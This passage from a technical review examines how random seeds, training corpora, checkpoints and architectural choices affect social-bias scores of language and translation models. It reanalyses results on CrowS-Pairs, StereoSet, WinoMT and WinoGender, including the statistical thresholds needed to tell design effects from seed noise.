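| Benchmark | Standard deviation across 10 seeds | Standard deviation across 25 corpora |
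|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| StereoSet | 0.84 | 1.14 |

This comparison had only one run per corpus, so the spread across corpora includes seed variation. If these larger models vary as much across seeds as Pythia 410M does, the seed accounts for roughly half of the variance in the last column.

The data do appear to affect bias scores. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.00 to 59.75, a span of 7.75 points, whereas seed variation alone would typically produce a span of about 5 points among 25 models. Many of the individual results are less certain. Retaining the top 10 percent of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus, but each version had only one run, so the difference could also be due to the seed.

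The same caution applies to mixtures of two corpora, Dolma and DCLM. As the share of DCLM rose from zero to 100 percent in steps of 25, the StereoSet scores were 60.97, 61.82, 61.40, 63.49 and 61.92. The scores don't rise or fall steadily, so the differences could easily be noise.

For some groups, bias scores varied less across training corpora than across seeds. The physical-appearance score, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.93 points across corpora and 5.91 across seeds. The gender score varied more across corpora (2.76 points) than across seeds (1.31). Removing Reddit from the training data moved the gender score closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but moved the race score closer to 50 on one and further from it on the other.

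The overall pattern across categories was more stable than these details. Disability had the highest average score both across seeds and across corpora, and religion and sexual orientation had the two lowest. This ordering is not a ranking of how severe the prejudice is, because each category is tested with different sentences.

### How early the scores settle

Bias scores rise early in training, along with general language ability. Yahia and colleagues tracked the CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. In a run with frequent early checkpoints, the score rose from 44.3 at step 1,000 to 55.9 at step 10,000. In the main run, it rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of training and ended at 59.7 after 1.9 million steps. Across the main run's checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. This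 might explain why the two unstable Pythia runs, which had learned less, also had low bias scores.

The score kept fluctuating after the early rise. It was 61.1 at step 1,050,000 and 58.1 at step 1,230,000, a drop of 3 points within one run. The choice of checkpoint can therefore affect the score about as much as the choice of seed.

To test whether the bias reflects the corpus, Yahia and colleagues counted how often words appeared near each other. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

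$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are the frequencies of two words, and $P(u,v)$ is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. PMI is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance. In one test pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of "lazy" people and the other as full of "diligent" people. The researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", then checked whether a larger difference went with a preference for the stereotyped sentence.

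From training step 2,000 onwards, word pairings in the corpus correlated consistently with bias in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks. The correlation remained after controlling for word frequency and sentence length, and it held for most bias categories. This does not prove that the word pairings caused the bias, but it fits the view that the corpus largely determines which stereotypes a model learns.

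Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, barely changed OLMo 2 1B's overall score, which was 59.75 before and 59.69 after. Tests of the model's internal activations also showed little change. Scores for individual categories changed more. Sexual orientation fell from 48.4 to 40.9, a difference of seven pairs, and nationality rose from 53.2 to 57.9.

### Benchmarks that disagree

The choice of benchmark can change which model looks more biased. Among the ten Pythia runs, the two with the highest CrowS-Pairs scores have two of the four lowest StereoSet scores. The rank correlation between the benchmarks across these runs is only about 0.2.

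In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) studied this disagreement in the gender sections of the two benchmarks. They tested 19 bidirectional models: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models, and versions that other researchers had altered to reduce bias. With the original sentences, the rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.325, which was not statistically significant.

An expert then removed test sentences that had nothing to do with gender, corrected confusing ones, and rewrote each pair so that its sentences differed only in gender. Both benchmarks now also used the same scoring method. The correlation rose, but only to 0.447.

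Zakizadeh and Pilehvar attribute much of the remaining disagreement to the kinds of stereotype each benchmark contains. They sorted the sentences into personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviours made up 53.5 percent of the sentences in CrowS-Pairs but only 22.0 percent in StereoSet. When they gave the four kinds equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.667.

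The mix of stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was just 0.303 even for sentences about roles and behaviours alone. Small samples probably contribute too. The repaired CrowS-Pairs section has 187 pairs, which gives each score a binomial error of nearly 4 points, enough to weaken the correlation even if both benchmarks measured the same thing.

Comparing architectures on a single benchmark could be misleading. On the repaired CrowS-Pairs sentences, the unaltered smaller BERT scored 55.98 and the unaltered ALBERT scored 50.27, so ALBERT seems nearly free of gender bias. On StereoSet, both scored 62.24.

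Yahia and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo models strongly tended to choose certain answer letters, whatever the question. Because BBQ spreads stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, such a model can have a BBQ bias score near zero while still showing stereotypical bias on other benchmarks.

### How large a difference must be

Suppose two architectures have the same average bias score and the same seed variation. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. If $s$ is the standard deviation estimated from ten runs, chance alone will produce a difference larger than

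$$2.26\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.2\,s$$

about 5 percent of the time. The factor 2.26 comes from the $t$-distribution and allows for the small number of runs.

Based on the Pythia figures, two single runs must differ by about 4 points on CrowS-Pairs or 3 points on StereoSet before the gap can be distinguished from seed variation. The threshold for a single CrowS-Pairs category is about 4 points for gender, 7 for race, 12 for disability and 19 for physical appearance. A study that checks all nine categories needs higher thresholds, because if the categories were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one crossed its threshold even if the architectures did not differ in bias.

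By this standard, the seed could explain the 1.9-point StereoSet gap between the smaller BERT and the smallest GPT-2, but probably not the 3.7-point gap between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. These judgements assume that BERT and GPT-2 scores vary as much across seeds as those of Pythia 410M, which is uncertain. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 2.2 points for the CrowS-Pairs standard deviation.

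A claim about how models treat a group in general, beyond the benchmark's own sentences, must also allow for which sentences the benchmark includes. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of the 65 disability pairs. If neither model is more biased, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The gap would need to reach roughly 14 points to be convincing, even with no seed variation.

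Averaging scores over several runs of each architecture makes smaller effects detectable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar benefit for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). Scores varied moderately across three fine-tuning seeds, but the scores averaged across seeds correlated strongly with those of a fully fine-tuned model. Reducing the error from a small set of test sentences requires more sentences, not more runs.

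## Language models trained from scratch with different designs

Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, trained 243 small language models from scratch and measured their bias scores on CrowS-Pairs. The models differ in depth, number of attention heads and type of attention, and many share the same training text, which allows many same-data comparisons. They conclude that depth and heads make no systematic difference and that sparse attention brings scores closer to 0.5. However, their evidence on depth and heads rules out only strong effects, and their scores suggest that sparse attention made the models choose stereotyped sentences more often.

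### The models and their training text

Of the 243 models, 81 are n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous $n-1$ words by counting how often each sequence occurs in the training text. They have order $n$ = 2, 4 or 6 and use one of three kinds of smoothing, which gives some probability to sequences that never occur in that text. The other 162 are causal transformers with 2, 4 or 6 layers, 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and softmax or sparse attention. All the transformers use LayerNorm, so they can't be used to compare normalisation methods.

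The training text comes from copies of English Wikipedia made in 2018, 2020 and 2024, with about 1.54 million sentences from each. GPT-4o generated another 1,000 stereotyped sentences, such as "Chefs are always yelling in the kitchen." Kabir and colleagues trained each design on Wikipedia alone, on Wikipedia plus a third of these sentences, and on Wikipedia plus all of them. The full set makes up only 0.07 percent of the text.

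The transformers are tiny by current standards. Their token vectors have 128 entries, and each model trained for 20 to 30 minutes, with ten passes through its text. Kabir and colleagues score a sentence by adding up the log probabilities of all its tokens, including the word that names the group, which Nangia and colleagues had left out.

### N-gram models and tied pairs

These are the average scores of the n-gram models trained on Wikipedia alone:

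| Smoothing | $n=2$ | $n=4$ | $n=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.506 | 0.406 | 0.257 |
| Add-λ | 0.504 | 0.405 | 0.256 |
| Kneser-Ney | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.488 |

With Laplace and add-λ smoothing, the score falls steeply as the model uses more context, with rank correlations between −0.94 and −0.96. Kabir and colleagues suggest that models using more context develop an anti-stereotypical bias or become unstable, and that Kneser-Ney smoothing reduces bias.

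Tied pairs offer a simpler explanation. Laplace smoothing adds 1 to every count:

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{C(c,w)+1}{C(c)+V}$$

Here $C(c,w)$ is how often word $w$ follows context $c$, $C(c)$ is how often the context occurs, and $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, 794,485 for the 2018 text. If a context never occurs, both counts are zero and every word has the same probability, $1/V$. One CrowS-Pairs item ends with someone spitting out "the Indian food" or "the American food". The five-word sequence before "Indian" probably never occurs in the training text, so a six-word model gives "Indian" and "American" the same probability. "Food" also gets the same probability in both sentences, so the sentences tie.

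The bias score counts a tie as a choice against the stereotype. If the model tied on 49 percent of pairs and split the rest evenly, it would score about 0.26 even with no preference between groups. Add-λ smoothing also gives every word a probability of $1/V$ after an unseen context, which would explain why its scores are almost identical to Laplace's. Kneser-Ney smoothing falls back on shorter contexts that the model has seen, which breaks most ties. Its scores stay within 2 points of 0.5 at every order.

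### Softmax and sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced sparsemax as a replacement for softmax that can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. It takes a list of scores $z$ and finds the nearest list of non-negative weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\|p-z\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{sparsemax}(z)_i=\max(z_i-\tau,\,0)$$

The second formula computes the answer by subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replacing any negative result with zero, where $\tau$ is chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

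Suppose a head gives three earlier tokens the scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. The right threshold is 0.3:

| Token | Score | Score minus 0.3 | Sparsemax weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| said | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| the | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |

Softmax attention always gives some weight to a word like "the", whereas sparsemax attention can give it none. Martins and Astudillo tested both on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that sparsemax performed about as well as softmax while giving weight to fewer words.

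It is unclear whether Kabir and colleagues tested sparsemax. They say so in their main text, but in their appendix they describe the sparse models as limiting attention to a fixed window of two tokens around each position. These designs are very different, because a sparsemax head can select words well outside that window, such as one at the start of a long sentence.

With a two-token window, information can travel back only two tokens per layer. In the invented sentence "Old people in our town never learn new tricks", where each word is one token, a two-layer model predicting "tricks" from the position of "new" can use nothing earlier than "our". It would give "tricks" the same probability if the sentence began with "Young". A model like this could score near 0.5 because it can't connect the group with the stereotype.

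### Depth, heads and attention type

Kabir and colleagues found no significant correlation between the bias score and the number of layers or heads. The 12 rank correlations range from −0.24 to 0.28, and the smallest $p$-value is 0.158. Each correlation uses 27 models, so only a correlation of about 0.38 or more would have been significant. Each model was also trained on one of three Wikipedia copies, and average scores differed by up to 13 points between copies, which could hide a smaller effect of depth. The results are evidence against a strong trend between two and six layers, but current models are far deeper.

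To compare attention types, Kabir and colleagues averaged the distance of each model's score from 0.5. The average was 0.054 for softmax models and 0.027 for sparse ones, so they conclude that sparse attention is better at reducing bias. But this measure ignores direction, so scores of 0.46 and 0.54 count equally.

The sparse models scored higher in 22 of the 27 combinations of layers, heads and training text, lower in three and the same in two. On average, they scored about 3 points higher.

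| Training text | Average score, softmax | Average score, sparse | Distance from 0.5, softmax | Distance from 0.5, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| With a third of the stereotypes | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| With all the stereotypes | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

The distances in this table are smaller than the published ones because they were calculated after averaging scores over the three Wikipedia copies. Almost all of the sparse models' advantage comes from training on Wikipedia alone, where softmax models scored well below 0.5, so any increase brought scores closer to 0.5. With all the stereotypes added, sparse models scored above 0.5 on average and their advantage disappeared.

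An increase this consistent probably isn't due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. Kabir and colleagues trained one model per design on each Wikipedia copy, so their standard deviations measure differences between copies, not differences between random seeds. The increase also did not appear in a smaller experiment on three separate sets of 100,000 sentences from the 2020 copy, where softmax models averaged 0.450 and sparse models 0.441.

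The increase also doesn't show that sparse attention makes a model more prejudiced. Bias scores tend to rise as a model learns more about language, as they did in OLMo 2 1B. If the sparse models learned faster from this small amount of text, they would score higher for that reason alone. A fair test would compare models that predict ordinary text equally well.

The Wikipedia copy affected scores more than the attention type did. With softmax attention and no added stereotypes, the average score was 0.34 for the 2018 copy, 0.47 for 2020 and 0.45 for 2024. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to changes in Wikipedia over time. But the samples also differ in size. All three have the same number of sentences, but their average sentence lengths are 22, 29 and 15 words, so the 2020 sample has almost twice as much text as the 2024 one.

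### Adding stereotypes to the training text

Adding stereotyped sentences barely changed the n-gram models, whose scores rose by 1 point at most. Kabir and colleagues report a strong, nearly linear increase for transformers. Separating the scores by Wikipedia copy shows a less regular pattern:

| Wikipedia copy | Softmax: none, a third, all | Sparse: none, a third, all |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.34, 0.44, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.48, 0.52 |
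| 2020 | 0.47, 0.51, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.50 |
| 2024 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.52 |

Most of the increase comes from the 2018 copy. With the 2020 copy, adding every stereotype did not change the result for either kind of transformer. On the 2018 copy, the increase with all the stereotypes was also larger for softmax models (14 points) than for sparse models (9 points), but there is no sign of this difference on the other two copies.

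Even the 2018 increase may come from the style of the added sentences rather than their stereotyped content. These sentences are short, general statements about groups of people, much like those in CrowS-Pairs and unlike most of Wikipedia. Kabir and colleagues did not add a matching set of neutral or anti-stereotyped sentences, which would have separated the two effects.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model must learn enough language before bias appears. They mixed the 1,000 stereotyped sentences with 1,000, 100,000 or 1.5 million ordinary ones. Scores stayed low in the smallest mixture, even though half its sentences were stereotyped, and passed 0.5 only with far more text.

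Kabir and colleagues also trained larger models based on GPT-2, with 12 to 14 million parameters. Adding stereotypes moved their scores slightly in the opposite direction:

| Stereotypes added | Larger GPT-2 models | Small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.433 |
| A third | 0.500 | 0.483 |
| All | 0.491 | 0.524 |

They conclude that larger models are less affected by bias in the data. The larger models' total change was 2.2 points, which could be noise because the standard deviation at each level is about 3 points. These models also started above 0.5 when trained only on Wikipedia. If the small models' lower score of 0.433 reflected an anti-stereotypical bias in Wikipedia, the larger models should have learned it too.

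### What an untrained model scores

A score of 0.433 may reflect how little a model has learned. Yahia and colleagues tested Pythia 1B before training, when its weights were random, and it scored 0.436 on the revised CrowS-Pairs. An untrained OLMo 2 1B scored 0.461. These scores cannot reflect learned stereotypes.

Untrained models do not score 0.5, partly because of sentence length. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, $1/V$, where $V$ is now its vocabulary size. The log probability of a sentence with $T$ tokens is therefore about $-T\log V$. Yahia and colleagues divide this by the sentence's length in bytes, so the sentence with more bytes per token scores higher.

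One CrowS-Pairs item is about a gay man who goes to Miami, and the other version replaces "gay" with "straight". If every word and the full stop are single tokens, both versions have 15 tokens, but the first has 68 bytes and the second has 73. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would assign them log-probabilities per byte of −2.39 and −2.22. The anti-stereotyped sentence scores higher only because "straight" is a longer word.

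This could explain much of an untrained model's bias profile:

| Category | Untrained Pythia 1B | Untrained OLMo 2 1B | Trained Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.215 | 0.280 | 0.462 |
| Religion | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.396 |
| Nationality | 0.329 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Age | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.549 |
| Race | 0.439 | 0.526 | 0.547 |
| Disability | 0.446 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.684 |
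| Physical appearance | 0.556 | 0.431 | 0.653 |
| Gender | 0.578 | 0.569 | 0.584 |
| All | 0.436 | 0.461 | 0.559 |

The untrained gender score may be above 0.5 because "women" and "she" are longer than "men" and "he". Training raised Pythia's gender score by less than 1 point and its sexual-orientation score by 25 points, but the trained model still scores below 0.5 on sexual orientation. A category's final score therefore depends partly on how its sentences are worded. The change from the untrained score may be a better guide to what the model learned.

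The close match between 0.433 and 0.436 could be a coincidence. Kabir and colleagues used the original CrowS-Pairs, and Yahia and colleagues used the revised version. The models also use different tokenisers, which can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The two untrained models give a rough idea of how much these differences could matter. They differ by 2.5 points overall and 12.5 points on physical appearance, although their architectures and random weights also differ.

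The scoring rules differ most. Kabir and colleagues do not divide by length, so an untrained model would favour the sentence with fewer tokens. In the Miami example, the two sentences would score nearly the same, and random differences would determine which scored higher. The untrained score under their rule could be higher or lower than 0.436. They could measure this score by testing their models before training.

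Pythia 1B's scores early in training are further evidence that a low score can come from too little training. Its overall score fell from 0.436 to 0.387 by step 32, and its race score fell from 0.439 to 0.262 by step 64. The overall score did not pass 0.5 until step 4,000. A model that has learned a little can therefore score lower than one that has learned nothing, possibly because it first learns which words are common.

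The small transformers trained on the 2018 copy made ten passes over about 34 million words. If Pythia 1B used the same batch size as Pythia 410M, it had been trained on a similar amount of text between steps 128 and 256, when it scored 0.40 to 0.44. The comparison is rough because Pythia is much larger and its training text rarely repeated a sentence. Still, the small transformers' scores of 0.34 to 0.47 are weak evidence that Wikipedia has an anti-stereotypical bias.

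### Do the category results hold up?

Kabir and colleagues found that sexual orientation had the highest bias score and nationality the lowest, in n-gram models and both kinds of transformer. In the ten trained Pythia models from the seed comparison, sexual orientation had the second-lowest score. The order of the categories therefore differs between the two studies.

The wording of the sentences could explain both results. When scores are not divided by length, a short or common group name raises a sentence's score. If "gay" is more common in Wikipedia than "straight" or "heterosexual", or the tokeniser splits "heterosexual" into several pieces, the stereotyped sentence has an advantage. "American" is probably more common than "Indian", which would favour the anti-stereotyped sentence in many nationality pairs. Dividing by bytes favours longer words, which would favour the anti-stereotyped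 sentence for sexual orientation. Nobody has tested this explanation by scoring the same models under both rules.

Kabir and colleagues' category sizes also differ from the benchmark's. They list 180 pairs for nationality and 64 for disability, but the original benchmark has 159 and 60. They list 208 for religion, but even the larger revised benchmark has only 111. Some pairs may therefore be in the wrong category.

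Kabir and colleagues also claim that transformers amplify bias about sexual orientation more than n-gram models do, because their $t$-statistics are larger (4.5 to 8.3, compared with 3 to 6.4 for n-gram models). But a $t$-statistic also grows when results vary less across models or when more models are tested, so a larger value doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias. All the models were also tested on the same 84 questions about sexual orientation, so the test can't show that their results would be similar on new questions.

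The same category ranked first in all three kinds of model, including those that use only one word of context. This suggests that the training text and the benchmark affected the broad order of the categories more than architecture did. The transformers' bias profiles could still differ in smaller ways.

### Shared and separate translation models

Stronger evidence that architecture affects bias comes from machine translation. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) compares two designs for systems that translate between several languages. Both use encoders, which turn the source sentence into vectors, and decoders, which write the translation. The shared design has one encoder and one decoder for all the languages, while the language-specific design has a separate encoder and decoder for each language.

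Both designs used transformers with six layers and eight heads, trained on the same European Parliament proceedings in English, German, Spanish and French. Each pair of languages had about 2 million sentences. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a million extra pairs of English and Russian sentences.

They tested gender bias with WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences. In one, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and "she" means the developer. A German, Spanish or French translation must use a masculine or feminine form for "developer", and "she" is the only clue to which is right. The table gives accuracy and two gaps. The gender gap measures how much better the system does with men than with women. The stereotype gap measures how much better it does when a person's gender fits the occupation's stereotype.

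| Training languages | Translation into | Accuracy: shared, separate | Gender gap: shared, separate | Stereotype gap: shared, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Russian | German | 53.9, 56.3 | 23.6, 17.5 | 8.3, 7.8 |
| Without Russian | Spanish | 51.7, 54.2 | 24.8, 20.7 | 5.5, 7.6 |
| Without Russian | French | 45.6, 45.8 | 25.0, 28.5 | 0.1, 5.6 |
| With Russian | German | 51.7, 65.5 | 28.5, 8.6 | 6.8, 8.1 |
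| With Russian | Spanish | 44.8, 57.9 | 43.4, 14.6 | 6.8, 21.5 |
| With Russian | French | 43.7, 49.1 | 36.9, 21.5 | 2.3, 11.4 |
| With Russian | Russian | 35.4, 32.1 | 33.0, 36.0 | 6.3, 11.6 |

The separate design was more accurate in six of the seven comparisons and had a smaller gender gap in five. Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that architecture by itself affects gender bias.

The separate system also had a larger stereotype gap in six comparisons. The researchers argue that the shared system's smaller gap reflects its low accuracy, not an absence of bias. A system that treated everyone as male would be right about 47 percent of the time and have a stereotype gap near zero, because its output would not depend on occupation. The shared system came close to this in Spanish after the researchers added Russian. The separate system made more use of gender information but also relied more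 on stereotypes, so which design is less biased depends on the measure.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study reports one system per design and set of languages, with no estimate of variation across random seeds. Adding Russian raised the separate system's German accuracy by 9 points but barely changed its translation quality (22.01 to 22.06 BLEU). Without Russian, the largest difference between the designs was 2.5 points. If retraining alone can change accuracy as much as adding Russian did, differences of that size are weak evidence that design matters. The 13- and 14-point differences for Spanish and German with Russian are harder to attribute to retraining.

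The designs also differ in total size. With five languages, the separate design has five encoders and five decoders, though it uses only one of each for any translation. The shared system must fit every language into a single encoder and decoder. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues suggest in *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, a later version of the study, that this makes it lose features that matter only to some languages, such as grammatical gender. A larger shared system might keep them, and the cause would then be limited capacity rather than sharing itself.

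To investigate the cause, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the encoder's vectors for "The" and the occupation. These words do not reveal gender, so any information about it must come from the rest of the sentence. The classifier did better with the separate design, which suggests that this design's encoder had carried more information from "she" into the vector for "developer".

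They also measured how evenly the decoder spread its attention when producing the first gendered word, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the tokens' contributions divided by their mean). It is zero if every token contributes equally and grows as a few tokens dominate. In the decoder's first layer, attention was more concentrated in the shared system than in the separate one for German, Spanish and French. The later version found that the shared system focused on "The" and the occupation, while the separate system drew more on the rest of the sentence, which includes the pronoun.

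This fits the idea that architecture affects bias by changing which context a model uses. But a system trained only on English and German concentrated its attention heavily in the second layer and still reached 64.1 percent accuracy, probably because its vector for "The" already contained the person's gender. Concentrated attention is therefore harmful only if the words the model attends to lack the necessary information. The researchers did not change either factor directly, so they could not show that either caused the errors.

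The later version leaves out the Russian experiments, where the designs differed most. It adds the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which should be close to 1. The separate design lowered this ratio from 3.87 to 2.92 in German and from 4.09 to 3.66 in Spanish, but raised it from 3.88 to 4.63 in French.

### Other forms of attention

Attention can also increase bias if it lets a single word dominate. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) compared several kinds of neural network that classify text as abusive or harmless. On the smaller of two datasets, networks that focus on particular words tended to have larger gender gaps in false positives (harmless sentences marked as abusive). These included a recurrent network with self-attention and a convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response to each feature. The study suggests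 that such networks become better at finding useful words but also at picking up misleading ones. For example, if a dataset often pairs "women" with abuse, the network may treat the word itself as evidence of abuse.

In the translation study, by contrast, wider attention helped because the decoder had to find the pronoun. The effect of focused attention may therefore depend on the task, because ignoring most of a sentence helps when the remaining words are the relevant evidence.

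There is very little evidence on whether the forms of attention used in current language models affect demographic bias. A direct test would train matched models with separate or grouped key and value heads, or with full or sliding-window attention, and compare their biases. Such experiments are rare, if any exist. If Kabir and colleagues' appendix is correct, their sparse models are a small test of sliding-window attention, but a two-token window is far narrower than those in practical models. More recent work often studies models that are already trained. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), for example, switches off individual heads in BERT, GPT-2 and smaller versions of both, none of which uses grouped-query or sliding-window attention.

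## Comparisons of released language models

Released models are far larger and better trained than the small transformers of Kabir and colleagues, but developers rarely release two models that differ in only one respect. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came closest with the Ettin suite, presented in *Seq vs Seq*.

### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Ettin pairs an encoder with a decoder at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoder uses the same attention direction and type of training objective as BERT, and the decoder uses those of GPT-2. Both models in a pair have the same depth, width, number of heads, tokeniser and training data. Most pairs were trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the 1B pair was trained on a third as many because computing power was limited.

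Weller and colleagues tested the models on WinoGender's pronoun questions, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy with its standard error, followed by a stereotype gap.

| Size | Encoder accuracy | Decoder accuracy | Encoder stereotype gap | Decoder stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 50.6 ± 1.9 | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 32M | 53.2 ± 1.9 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
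| 68M | 56.1 ± 1.9 | 54.2 ± 1.9 | −0.8 | 2.9 |
| 150M | 57.5 ± 1.8 | 54.7 ± 1.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 400M | 70.3 ± 1.7 | 55.3 ± 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 1B | 68.2 ± 1.7 | 56.7 ± 1.8 | 1.7 | 7.9 |

The stereotype gaps can be calculated from the published accuracies. WinoGender has 480 sentences with "he" or "she". The right answer fits the occupation's usual gender in half of them and goes against it in the other half. The gap is the accuracy on the first half minus the accuracy on the second.

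The encoder was 15.0 points more accurate at 400M and 11.5 points more accurate at 1B, far more than the choice of test sentences would explain. At the four smaller sizes, the models differed by less than 3 points. Weller and colleagues trained each model once, so the standard errors don't include variation between seeds. But in the MultiBERTs experiment, WinoGender accuracy barely changed from seed to seed, so retraining probably wouldn't remove a 15-point difference.

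Even if the two designs differ in accuracy, there is no sign that either resolves one gender's pronouns better than the other's. In all 12 models, accuracy for "he" and "she" differed by no more than 2.5 points, less than the gap's standard error of about 4.5 points.

The stereotype gaps are more suggestive, because the decoder's gap is larger at every size. The 1B decoder got 60.0 percent right when the answer fitted the stereotype and 52.1 percent right when it did not, so most of its small advantage over guessing came from sentences where a stereotype helps. But the two 1B models' gaps differ by only about 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about as large. All six sizes were also tested on the same sentences, so their results are not six independent tests.

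The format of the test may explain part of the encoders' higher accuracy, because they were not better at resolving pronouns in general. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, another test of pronoun resolution, the 400M encoder scored 70.7 and the decoder 71.8. At 1B, the decoder led by 3.3 points.

### Which pronoun the models choose

Because WinoGender was hard for the small models, Weller and colleagues also tried an easier task. They took the 240 sentences that go against an occupation's usual gender and had each model choose between a male, a female and a neutral pronoun. The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did. Both favoured male pronouns over female ones, the decoders slightly more so. Larger decoders chose male pronouns steadily less often, while the encoders showed no consistent trend with size. The sentences are split evenly between male and female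 pronouns, so the test set does not explain the preference for male ones.

The two kinds of model needed different scoring methods. An encoder filled in a hidden pronoun, whereas a decoder chose the version of the whole sentence that it found most likely. In theory these methods measure the same thing. If $r$ is the rest of the sentence, then

$$P(\text{she}\mid r)=\frac{P(\text{she},r)}{P(\text{she},r)+P(\text{he},r)+P(\text{they},r)+\cdots}$$

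The denominator is the same for every pronoun, so the pronoun that makes the full sentence most likely is also the most likely to fill the gap. Two models that had learned the same distribution would choose the same pronoun under either method. This equivalence fails if "they" needs a different verb form, as in "she was" and "they were". A decoder's score then includes the probability of the changed verb, which could make "they" score higher or lower than it would with an encoder.

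Weller and colleagues attribute the neutral pronouns to the encoders' training objective. Their experiment can't show that the objective was the cause, because the encoders and decoders also differed in attention direction and in the number of predictions they made during training. A decoder makes a prediction at every token, while the encoders predicted only the 30 percent of tokens that the researchers hid, or 15 percent in the last phase of training.

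### Can the cross-trained models separate attention from objective?

Attention direction and training objective are hard to separate. A model with bidirectional attention cannot usefully learn next-token prediction because its input already includes the next token. Causal attention can be combined with predicting hidden tokens, but Ettin does not include that combination.

Ettin does include models that switched sides. Weller and colleagues took each finished decoder and continued training it as an encoder for 50 billion tokens, and they did the reverse with each finished encoder. The 1B models again received a third of that amount. These are the WinoGender accuracies for the two largest sizes:

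| Training history | 400M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder throughout | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| Decoder, then encoder | 55.1 | 57.9 |
| Encoder, then decoder | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Decoder throughout | 55.3 | 56.7 |

Only the models that were encoders throughout training did well. A decoder converted to an encoder gained almost nothing, and an encoder converted to a decoder lost its whole advantage, so neither the final form of attention nor early training as an encoder determines the result by itself.

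These results separate the effects of a model's earlier training from those of its final form, but each switch changed both the attention and the training objective. The second stage was only 2.5 percent as long as the original training, and it reused the high-quality text from the end of the first stage. A longer second stage might have produced a better encoder. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to train a causal model and a bidirectional model to fill in the same hidden tokens.

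### Gemma and RecurrentGemma

Google's Gemma and RecurrentGemma allow a comparison between full attention and a mostly recurrent design. *RecurrentGemma* (Botev, De and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that combines recurrent layers with attention limited to the latest 2,048 tokens. Google (2024) states in the RecurrentGemma model card that the model uses the same training data and data processing as Gemma. The two families also have similar tokenisers and general ability. Gemma 2B averaged 45.0 across 18 ordinary benchmarks, and RecurrentGemma 2B averaged 44.6.

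The amount of training differs, however. Gemma 2B was trained on 3 trillion tokens and RecurrentGemma 2B on 2 trillion. The difference is greater between the larger models, with 6 trillion tokens for Gemma 7B and 2 trillion for RecurrentGemma 9B.

Google's (2024) model card for Gemma gives bias results only for the instruction-tuned models, so the fair comparison is with the tuned versions of RecurrentGemma. Gemma 1.1 is a later release of the tuned Gemma models.

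| Benchmark | Gemma 1.0 2B | Gemma 1.1 2B | Recurrent-Gemma 2B | Gemma 1.0 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Recurrent-Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.8 | 45.9 | 43.4 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 39.5 |
| BBQ, short texts | 62.6 | 59.0 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 67.1 |
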